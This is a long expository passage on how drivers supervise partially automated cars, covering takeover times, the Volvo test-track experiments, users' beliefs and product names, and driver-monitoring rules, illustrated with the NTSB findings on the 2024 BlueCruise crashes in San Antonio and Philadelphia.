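Simulators let researchers test everyone on the same road. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car and gave them no other task. When driving by hand, they looked mainly at the road. With the automation on, they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed the automation's status, including upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Watching such a display is a form of supervision, but the display cannot reveal a failure that the system does not report.

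Halin and colleagues let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked during six simulated drives of about eight minutes each. The drivers used it less in complex traffic, but doing mental arithmetic while driving had no significant effect on how much they used it. This lack of measurable adjustment to mental workload is a weakness in any arrangement that relies on drivers to judge when they are fit to supervise.

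### The steps of a takeover

After something goes wrong, the driver goes through several steps, which can overlap. For example, a hand can reach for the wheel while the eyes are still searching. The delays in the table are average differences between experimental conditions, from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies.

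| Step | What the driver does | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the request or the hazard | A request that is only visual: 1.41 seconds slower than one with sound |
| Look | Turns her eyes to the road | A visual task, even hands-free: 0.29 seconds |
| Understand | Works out what the traffic and her own car are doing | Other traffic nearby: 0.49 seconds |
| Decide | Chooses to brake, steer or carry on | Several possible responses |
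| Act | Moves hands and feet to the controls and uses them | A device in the hand: 1.33 seconds |
| Stabilize | Brings the car to a safe speed and position | Not part of takeover time as researchers measure it |

The physical movement can take longer than the thinking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay caused by handheld devices partly to the time needed to move the arms back to the wheel. Drivers may also need several looks to understand what has happened. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when the automation handed back control on real roads, drivers took shorter glances at the road and kept switching between it and the instrument panel, apparently to find out what the system had done.

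### Takeover times and the slow tail

The 129 studies produced 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers 85 meters in that time. Braking hard to a stop, at 7 meters per second squared, takes another 70 meters, so the driver needs about 155 meters in all. A driver using a handheld device needs another 42 meters.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, mainly because participants were given different tasks. In one experiment, they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. When people have more time, they use it to check mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time is not necessarily bad. A short one may only mean that the situation was urgent, and some drivers who reacted fast under pressure braked or steered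 so hard that they created a new hazard.

Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and the mean takeover time is a poor measure of how slow they are. Suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. Half the drivers take over within about 2.4 seconds. One in 20 needs more than 5.2 seconds, and one in 100 needs more than 7.2 seconds, by which time the car has traveled about 227 meters. If one driver in 200 is asleep and takes 20 seconds, the mean rises by less than a tenth of a second.

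The published mean take-over times can leave out the worst cases because, as Zhang and colleagues note, they exclude participants who never reacted. For reasons like this, the researchers decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. Earlier reviews, however, had judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds apparently adequate.

Drivers probably respond faster in these experiments than they would on the road. Participants in most of the studies went through more than one trial, and people responded about a second faster the second time they faced a takeover situation. An owner whose car fails for the first time after two years has had no such practice. However, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people may hurry less in a simulator because they know they cannot get hurt.

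For Level 2, the largest gap in the evidence is on silent failures, when the car gives no takeover request. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a request. Their mean was 2.40 seconds, but timing started when a visible critical event began, and the participants knew they were in an experiment about automated driving. When a study directly compared conditions with and without a request, drivers without one were 0.58 seconds slower. On the road there may be no clear starting point, because a car that is about to slow for a stopped vehicle looks the same as one that is not going to slow, and a driver looking at her phone will not see what the car is doing.

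### When drivers stayed attentive

Some experiments have found that partial automation leaves drivers as busy as before, or busier. For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2023), the AAA Foundation, the research arm of the US motoring association, trained 30 people on one of five Level 2 cars and had them drive two sections of highway with and without the automation. They also did a detection response task, which involves responding to a simple signal every few seconds. Slower responses indicate a higher workload. The results suggested that workload was higher with the automation on, so drivers may have been paying more attention to the road than when driving manually.

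That is a counterexample to the idea that people stop paying attention as soon as the car takes over. Halin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving. The meta-analysis suggests that workload may fall only for people experienced with automation, or on long drives. However, a high workload does not guarantee good supervision. Watching for rare events is tiring, and people can get worse at it even while finding it demanding. Drivers may also have been working hard to understand an unfamiliar system.

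These experiments differed from the less reassuring ones mostly in how familiar participants were with the car and how free they were to do other things. Newly trained participants in a controlled session have little reason to trust the car and no opportunity to do other tasks, such as answering email. The Volvo trial produced both results with the same people. In their first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B ate, groomed themselves and reached for things significantly less with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the last two weeks, they did these things more with Pilot Assist. People can evidently supervise a car attentively for a while, but the experiments so far do not show that they keep it up.

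### What a sound test must include

A sound test has to study the people who will use the system, after they have got used to it. They need to spend weeks driving as they ordinarily would, including on long and dull trips, with their phones in the car and the attention warnings set as they will be in the version sold. Cameras can record how often and for how long these drivers look away, but real failures will be too rare to show whether they take over in time. Researchers therefore have to stage failures when the driver does not expect them, on a closed track or in a good simulator.

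The staged failures should include some that occur without warning and reflect the system's known limits, such as a stationary car that the cruise control will not slow for. Each driver can provide only one first response, so later trials need separate analysis. Timing should start when the hazard becomes visible and stop when the car is under stable control. The results should include the full distribution of times, the drivers who never responded, and any collisions, near misses and violent maneuvers. A comparison group should face the same hazard while driving manually, because drivers of ordinary cars are distracted too. In the Volvo trial, they spent 10% to 19% of their time on other activities.

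The test also needs many drivers. The improved system in the earlier example needed a supervisor who missed no more than one failure in 100. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 drivers who each face one unexpected failure and all take over in time. Many takeover experiments had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 take over in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

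## Making sure supervisors know what the system cannot do

A driver who is watching the road can see a hazard in good time and still do nothing because she expects the car to handle it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018) used three test-track experiments to measure how often this happens. The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation.

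Each participant sat for 30 minutes at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance behind another car almost without error, mostly at 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, when the participant's car was about three seconds away from the obstacle. The obstacle had also been visible on a bend, 14 seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

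In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told that the car could drive the whole route by itself but that they should supervise it. The car braked automatically for the obstacle, and only one driver steered before it braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. These drivers had fuller instructions, and a message appeared on the instrument panel when they looked away for too long.

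| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Half-hour class with videos | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, as intended. From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into something they had looked at. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among the others. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

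The 28% figure is rough, because with 76 drivers the true share could plausibly lie between 19% and 39%. Even 19% is far above the one miss in 100 that the improved system in the earlier example could tolerate. The drivers knew they were in a study, and a few remarked that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. No group faced the same obstacle while driving by hand, so some of these crashes might have happened without automation. Attention also mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash.

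### What a supervisor has to know

Psychologists use the term "mental model" for what a person believes a system can do, cannot do and is doing now. A supervisor's mental model has to include the system's limits as situations she can recognize from her seat. Knowing that the car, at 70 mph, will not slow for a stopped vehicle is far more useful to her than knowing only that sensors have limitations.

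The supervisor also has to know which mode the car is in, because the limits change with the mode. She has to know what a failure looks like too, and often it has no visible sign because the car carries on as before. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on interviews with Tesla users, describes a driver who had learned to predict a failure. The driver was waiting to turn right with the automation on and watched a woman waiting to cross. The driver expected the car to turn into her when the light changed, and it began to do so.

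Finally, the driver has to know the latest point at which she can brake safely. A car at 70 mph needs about 70 meters to stop under hard braking. If she is 70 meters from an obstacle and waits one second to see whether the car will brake, she uses up 31 of those meters and hits the obstacle at about 47 mph. The safe rule is to brake where she would have braked driving by hand, whatever she thinks the car is about to do.

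### What users believe

Many regular users of these systems do not see their role this way. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed users of three Level 2 systems. They found that 53% of 200 users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of 202 users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of 202 users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their system as self-driving.

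People can feel comfortable without holding a false belief, and some of these people may have known that they were supposed to watch the road. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which announced the survey's results, many had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they should not have been.

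Design probably explains part of the gap between the systems. Super Cruise allows long periods of hands-free driving, while the other two required hands on the wheel essentially all the time. But the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, though both groups were mostly male. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of who buys it.

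Surveys of the general public show similar misunderstandings. In 2018, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems' Ability* (2018). In a later AAA survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, the figure was 22%, and nearly one in ten drivers believed it was possible to buy a car that drives while its owner sleeps. The drop is encouraging if the two surveys asked the same question in the same way.

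*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a research brief from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), used a sample representative of the US population aged 16 and over. It found that the level of automation people would choose shifted toward Level 2 between 2019 and 2025. Malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. That concern is sensible, but a driver who watches only for signs of a fault will not be expecting a design limit like BlueCruise's.

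### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is currently doing. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists it, along with faulty mental models, among the common problems with Level 2 systems. Researchers have observed drivers who thought the car was steering when the automation was off.

Drivers can make this kind of mistake with BlueCruise in several ways. A driver who speeds up past 80 mph may not notice the icon change when the system switches to hands-required mode. If she keeps her hands in her lap, she gets the first reminder after 15 seconds without steering input, when she has already traveled more than 500 meters. Automatic emergency braking is a separate setting, and the NTSB found that a driver can turn it off for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise. The hands-free icon therefore doesn't show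 whether emergency braking is available.

Switching between car brands adds to the difficulty because their systems respond differently to the same action. When the driver turns the wheel slightly, ProPILOT Assist keeps its lane centering on, Super Cruise suspends it until the driver stops steering, and Autopilot turns it off. Someone who moves from a Nissan to a Tesla may nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole and assume that the car is still steering. The IIHS survey found confusion even among regular users. Around 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, but some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout, which happens when a driver ignores attention warnings.

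### How uneventful trips build trust

It is reasonable, up to a point, to trust the car a little more after each trip without a problem. Someone who starts with no idea how often a system fails can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of a problem on the next trip. After *n* trips without a problem, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after ten trips and 0.2% after 500.

The mistake is to apply that estimate to a situation the driver has never encountered. If she never approached a stopped car at highway speed during the 500 trips, she has no experience of how her car responds to one. For that situation, *n* is still zero, and the formula gives a probability of one in two.

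Participants in the Volvo experiments reasoned this way. Asked why they had trusted the car, some mentioned how steadily it kept its lane and distance. One had expected it to brake for an obstacle because it had braked for the car in front throughout the drive. Half an hour was enough for drivers to build this trust, and seeing the car make an error did not reliably end it. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust in between, or that seeing one kind of failure did not prepare them for another.

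### Names and advertising

Drivers' beliefs about a system come only partly from experience on the road. An SAE International presentation on driver expectations separates direct sources, such as test drives and ownership, from indirect ones, such as news reports and blogs, which reach people before they have used the technology. A product's name is often the first indirect source they encounter.

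To test names by themselves, IIHS asked each participant about two systems, chosen at random from five, and gave the system's name but not the manufacturer's. The InsideEVs article *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, 33% with ProPILOT Assist and 27% with Super Cruise. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, twice the share for the other systems.

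Participants were randomly assigned a name, so differences between them are unlikely to explain these results. Prior knowledge of Autopilot may explain them, since many participants would have recognized the name as Tesla's. The ranking is also odd, because Super Cruise came last even though it is the only one of the three systems built for hands-free driving. A name can evidently lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system, though only overestimates are dangerous. Yet regular users of Super Cruise were the most likely of the three groups to treat the car as self-driving, possibly because its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song.

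California has treated the matter as false advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website described "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge concluded that both original terms were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective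 Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept both licenses.

Tesla also sued to overturn the decision. It argued that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing repeated statements that the car is not autonomous (Petrow-Cohen, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026), and that the DMV had produced no evidence of actual confusion among Californian consumers (heise, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In separate litigation in October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian customers to bring class-action claims over Tesla's self-driving statements (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

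Tesla's first argument does not settle what drivers believe, whatever the courts decide about the law. The Volvo participants had also been told clearly that they were responsible, in some cases a few days before they crashed. The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla's second argument is harder to dismiss, because the surveys show that many users overestimate these systems but not how much of that comes from the name. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the expectations of people who bought their cars before and after Tesla changed its wording.

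### Owner's manuals

The NTSB found that Ford's manual for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not mention that BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Ford chose this limit to prevent false braking. The manual's section on collision warning and emergency braking mentions that vehicles without tail lights are poorly detected at night, but not that the system has difficulty with stationary vehicles in general. It gives the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting both moving and stationary vehicles, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the car would respond to a stopped vehicle while traveling at 70 mph.

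The manual's general warnings describe adaptive cruise control as "not a crash warning or avoidance system" and make the driver responsible for watching the road at all times. They establish who is to blame after a crash, but they do not help a driver recognize when she has to act. For that, the manual would need a sentence such as "Above 65 mph, this car will not slow down for a stopped vehicle, so brake as soon as you see one."

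Such a sentence probably would not have prevented the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB attributed both to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. A driver who is not looking at the road cannot apply what she has read. The sentence would matter more for an attentive driver who sees a stopped car and waits for the system to respond.

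### Displays and the feel of the wheel

Many cars show the driver the surroundings as the system perceives them, which can expose a failure. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* took over because of an object in the road that did not appear on the screen. But a passenger had noticed the object by looking out of the window. Comparing the screen with the road takes time and requires the driver to look away from the road.

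The display can also be wrong. Another user stopped at a railroad crossing while a train went past. The screen showed a line of trucks, which then vanished, and the car accelerated toward the train until the driver braked. Even when the display shows an object correctly, it can mislead the driver, because the car may not brake for that object. A display would be more useful if it showed the car's planned actions, for example by marking the vehicle it was about to slow for.

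Drivers also draw conclusions from how the steering feels. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using a virtual-reality simulator with 24 students and researchers. The participants overtook traffic on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h (31 mph) and controlled only the steering. In each of eight automated trials, the car simulated a silent failure by steering toward a motorcyclist without warning.

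Half the trials used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted faster with shared control and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible, safe and so on.

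George and colleagues expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but a stronger sense of control went with slower reactions. Complacency does not explain this well, because shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control. If so, a driver's confidence after a near miss is a poor guide to how well she handled it.

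In written comments, individual participants said they felt more responsible in dangerous situations or when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on a straight, monotonous road or with no hand on the wheel. Most highway supervision takes place under the latter conditions. Participants also felt that the car "understood" them when its steering did not oppose theirs, although it was only following a prerecorded path. The study is small, and its participants knew that the automation could fail and experienced a failure in every trial, so it provides little evidence about unexpected failures. It suggests, however, that smooth steering can lead people to believe the car has abilities it lacks.

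### What training has achieved

The third Volvo experiment is a fair test of explicit training. It included a half-hour class on the driver's responsibilities and the system's limits, in which one video showed a car failing to detect an obstacle, so that the driver had to brake or steer. Of the 60 drivers who took the class, 52 (87%) realized at some point that they needed to intervene, compared with 12 of the 16 (75%) who had only read the manual. Crash rates were 27% with the class and 31% with only the manual.

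Both differences could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realized too late. They could probably have answered a written question about obstacles correctly, but they still waited a moment for the car to react.

Drivers also had little time to forget the class, which they took between one day and two weeks before the drive. Owners have to remember a limit for years, and they may never encounter it in that time. The month-long Volvo trial described earlier cannot show whether the emphasis of the training matters, because its groups also differed in mileage and software. Outside an experiment, getting owners to take any training at all is a further problem. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems (2026)*, a pilot study published through Virginia Tech, aimed to develop training that drivers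 will use.

These results favor teaching drivers what to do over teaching them facts about the system. A driver could practice braking for a stationary target at her usual braking point, with the automation on, until she no longer waits to see what the car does. A trial would have to establish whether that habit would last through months of uneventful driving.

### Testing understanding before and after use

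A carmaker, regulator or fleet operator can check what supervisors believe with a procedure like this:

1. List the situations in which the system will not act, taken from the engineers' specifications and not from the manual, which may omit some.
2. Before any instruction, describe each situation to people who resemble future users and ask what the car will do, what they would do, and how sure they are.
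3. Give them the instruction that real buyers will get, then ask again with different examples.
4. Repeat the questions after a month and after six months of ordinary driving, and after any software update that changes a limit.
5. Put some of the same people through an unexpected staged hazard, and compare what they do with what they answered.

The questions should ask for predictions. "Are you responsible for watching the road?" is too easy, because nearly everyone knows the expected answer. The questions below are for a 2022 Ford with BlueCruise.

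| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| You are doing 70 mph in hands-free mode. A car has been standing in your lane since before it came into view. Will yours slow down? | Do not count on it. Cruise control will not respond, and emergency braking may not. Brake now. |
| You accelerate from 75 to 85 mph in hands-free mode. Where should your hands be? | On the wheel. The car has changed to the hands-required mode. |
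| The hands-free icon is on. Is automatic emergency braking on too? | Not necessarily. It is a separate setting. |
| You enter a work zone where the limit drops from 55 to 45 mph and all lanes stay open. What will the car do? | Carry on at the same speed, unless the speed-limit function of the cruise control is on. |
| The car has given no warning for an hour. Does that mean it can see everything ahead? | No. It can miss something without giving a warning. |

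After a month, it is worth also asking drivers, "Has your car ever come up behind a stopped vehicle at highway speed, and what did it do?" A driver who answers "never" but is sure the car would stop has based her trust on trips that never included this situation. The statements George and colleagues used, such as "I felt responsible for the driving task", can show how attitudes change, but they cannot replace questions about what the car will do.

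An average score would hide the dangerous mistakes. A driver who wrongly thinks the car will brake for a stopped vehicle may kill somebody, while the opposite mistake leads to unnecessary braking. Each dangerous mistake should count as a failure however good the other answers are. By the rule of three, 60 people must all answer a question correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of users hold the dangerous belief. People who answer correctly but still wait in the staged test need practice rather than another explanation, because they already know the answer.

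## Monitoring the driver's attention

Even drivers who know exactly what their car cannot do must be watching when it fails. Most Level 2 cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and warns her if she seems inattentive. The sensors measure signs that usually accompany attention, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the windshield, rather than attention itself. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, the car's camera system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

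### What the sensors can and cannot detect

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. While the car steers itself, a sensor detects extra force from the driver's hands. If it detects none for a set time, a warning prompts the driver to hold the wheel. A driver with a light grip on a straight road may apply too little force to register and get a warning despite holding the wheel. A driver who is thinking about a text message but has a hand on the wheel may get no warning.

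According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, and its torque sensor detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The agency later asked six carmakers to develop a better way of monitoring drivers' attention than torque sensing alone. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now gives torque-only systems no points for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

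Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates which way they are pointing, and assigns the gaze to a zone of the car. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. The zones include the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen, the front side windows and the footwells. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield.

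Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) tests for several ways that drivers look away. These include "owl" movements, in which the whole head turns, and "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move while the head stays still, as when a driver looks down at a screen. A system that loses track of the eyes can still follow the head, but it will miss lizard movements. The protocol also requires monitoring to work for drivers from about 16 to 80 years old, with any skin tone, in full daylight or near-darkness, and behind a face mask or a long beard. If something blocks the camera's view, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds.

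A camera cannot distinguish a driver who is watching the traffic from one who is staring through the windshield while planning a meeting. In the Volvo test-track experiments, some drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

Ford's camera system does not detect drowsiness or impairment either. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it is unavailable when the automation is on, which is when drivers tend to become sleepier. Euro NCAP gives points for recognizing drowsiness, microsleep (eyes closed for one to two seconds) and sleep (three seconds or more). Detecting alcohol or drugs earns 2 of the 25 points for monitoring, and the protocol sets no detailed requirements for the warning.

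### How a gaze timer works

The designers of a camera system must decide how long a driver may look away from the road at one time, whether short glances away add up, and how long the driver must look back at the road to reset the count. They must also decide how the warnings escalate and what the car does if the driver never responds.

The 2022 Mach-E treats a driver as distracted once she has looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If she is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there, and a chime follows 3 seconds later if she has not looked up. If she is looking anywhere else, where she might not notice a message, the chime sounds immediately. The car then adds a continuous sound and an alert she can feel. If she still does not respond, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

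Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds resets Ford's 5-second warning timer. A 0.2-second look is about as long as a blink, and too short to judge whether a car ahead is moving. In theory, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and look back for 0.2, keeping her eyes off the road 96% of the time without ever getting a warning.

Adding up the glances closes most of this gap. Euro NCAP's protocol treats a driver as distracted if her glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count ends when she has looked at the road long enough to take in the situation fully. The NTSB gives this time as 2 seconds, but the October 2025 version of the protocol, which it cites, does not include that figure in its rule for adding up glances (Euro NCAP, 2025). Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) uses whatever reset time the carmaker declares.

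Even a 2-second reset allows a lot of inattention. Euro NCAP lets carmakers set the limit for a single glance away from the road at between 3 and 4 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and then back at the road for 2 seconds would stay below that limit and reset the count every time, even though her eyes were off the road 59% of the time.

The limit can also be looser when the automation is on. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) lets carmakers raise a 3-second limit to 4.5 seconds if the warnings depend on the driving conditions. In at least one demanding situation, such as complex traffic, the limit must stay the same as in manual driving. By the same ratio, a carmaker whose ordinary limit is 4 seconds could apparently allow 6 seconds, which is longer than Ford's 5 seconds.

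Euro NCAP counts a driver as unresponsive if she has not looked back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning, or if her eyes have been closed for 6 seconds. To earn points for this, the car must give a final, distinct warning and start an emergency stop no later than 5 seconds after that warning begins. A driver who faints could therefore travel for about 11 seconds, or 340 meters at 70 mph, before the car starts to slow.

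Both BlueCruise crashes involved stationary vehicles in a live lane, and a car that stops in its own lane creates the same hazard. Euro NCAP gives extra points to cars that can move to a slower lane or off the road before stopping.

### The San Antonio crash

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was traveling at about 75 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit was 70, and following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Its driver had a very high blood alcohol level, which may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

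The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet (about 400 meters) away, which gave the Ford driver nearly 12 seconds to see it. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The car's monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds. The distances in the table follow from his speed.

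| Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 167 meters |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 120 meters |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 107 meters |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 53 meters |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 40 meters |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 meters |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. When he first looked up, he was 120 meters from the Honda and needed about 80 meters to stop under hard braking, so he had just over a second to react. The next time he looked up, it was too late to stop. Each look at the road was long enough to reset the timer, so the car gave no warning in those five seconds. No glance at the screen exceeded 2 seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for in-car devices, so that limit on single glances would not have caught this pattern.

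He had received two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for either 5 or 8 seconds. The NTSB adds these glances to the 4 seconds at the end and concludes that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total is slightly too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first alert took place more than 30 seconds before the crash. The known glances within the last 30 seconds total about 10 to 13 seconds. He may have looked away at other times, since the record is complete only for the last five seconds.

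Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds looking away in any 30 might have produced a warning, but the alert times do not show whether he looked at the road between alerts for the 2 seconds needed to restart the count. If he never did, his total would have reached 10 seconds between 14 and 8 seconds before impact, because both long glances away fall within one 30-second period. If he did so after each alert, the count would have been only 4 seconds when he hit the Honda.

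A stricter limit of 3 to 4 seconds on single glances would have triggered the last alert 9 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8. But the driver was still about 270 meters from the Honda when the actual alert sounded, far enough to stop. Neither alert escalated, so he presumably looked up each time, but he then went back to the screen.

An earlier chime might have had the same result, so the response to repeated alerts matters at least as much as their timing. Euro NCAP gives bonus points to systems that lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip after three distractions within 30 minutes. This driver had two recorded alerts, so that rule would not have locked him out unless his accumulated short glances had counted as a third distraction.

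### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford with hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and both men died.

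The driver had received an alert to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the system recorded her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. The camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight. The NTSB also found that she was impaired by alcohol, which the system does not detect.

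The system registered no glance away from the road in those five seconds, so no rule about glance length would have triggered a warning. BlueCruise also did not lower its alert thresholds in work zones, but a lower threshold would not have triggered a warning in that time either. To warn her, a system would have had to identify what she was looking at or detect that she was unfit to drive.

### What regulators and rating programs demand

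Two voluntary ratings and two legal rules now set requirements for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. None of them is a US federal standard.

| Scheme | Who must comply | When the driver should get a warning | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP (2026) | Nobody, but carmakers lose rating points if they do not | After one look away of 3 to 4 seconds, or 10 seconds of glances within 30; the single-glance limit may be longer with automation on | Recognition of phone use and sleep, and an emergency stop if the driver does not respond |
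| IIHS safeguard ratings | Nobody; this is also a rating | Two kinds of alert within 15 seconds of inattention, and a stronger response by 20 seconds | Monitoring of both gaze and hands, and slowing of the car if the driver does not respond |
| EU distraction-warning rule | All new cars since July 2026 | After a look away of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h (31 mph), or 6 seconds at lower speeds | Warnings in manual driving as well as with partial automation |
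| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems sold in countries that apply it | After a look away of about 5 seconds | Escalating warnings, then a controlled stop, and limits on switching the system on again after repeated inattention |

The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen would have satisfied all of the single-glance limits, so the differences between those limits matter less than whether a scheme adds up short glances.

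Euro NCAP's ratings give carmakers a growing incentive to monitor drivers' attention. Auto Express reported that monitoring for drowsiness and distraction earned 2 points before 2026 and now earns up to 25. Euro NCAP also grades Level 2 systems separately. It scores the quality of the automation and the engagement of the driver out of 100 each and uses the lower score, so a car with 90 for automation and 60 for engagement gets 60. This discourages carmakers from selling highly capable automation with weak monitoring, the combination most likely to make drivers complacent.

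IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, a few days after the Philadelphia crash. Of 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. BlueCruise was rated poor, although the NTSB said it compared favorably with other carmakers' systems. IIHS also tests whether drivers can deliberately defeat the systems, as some try to do.

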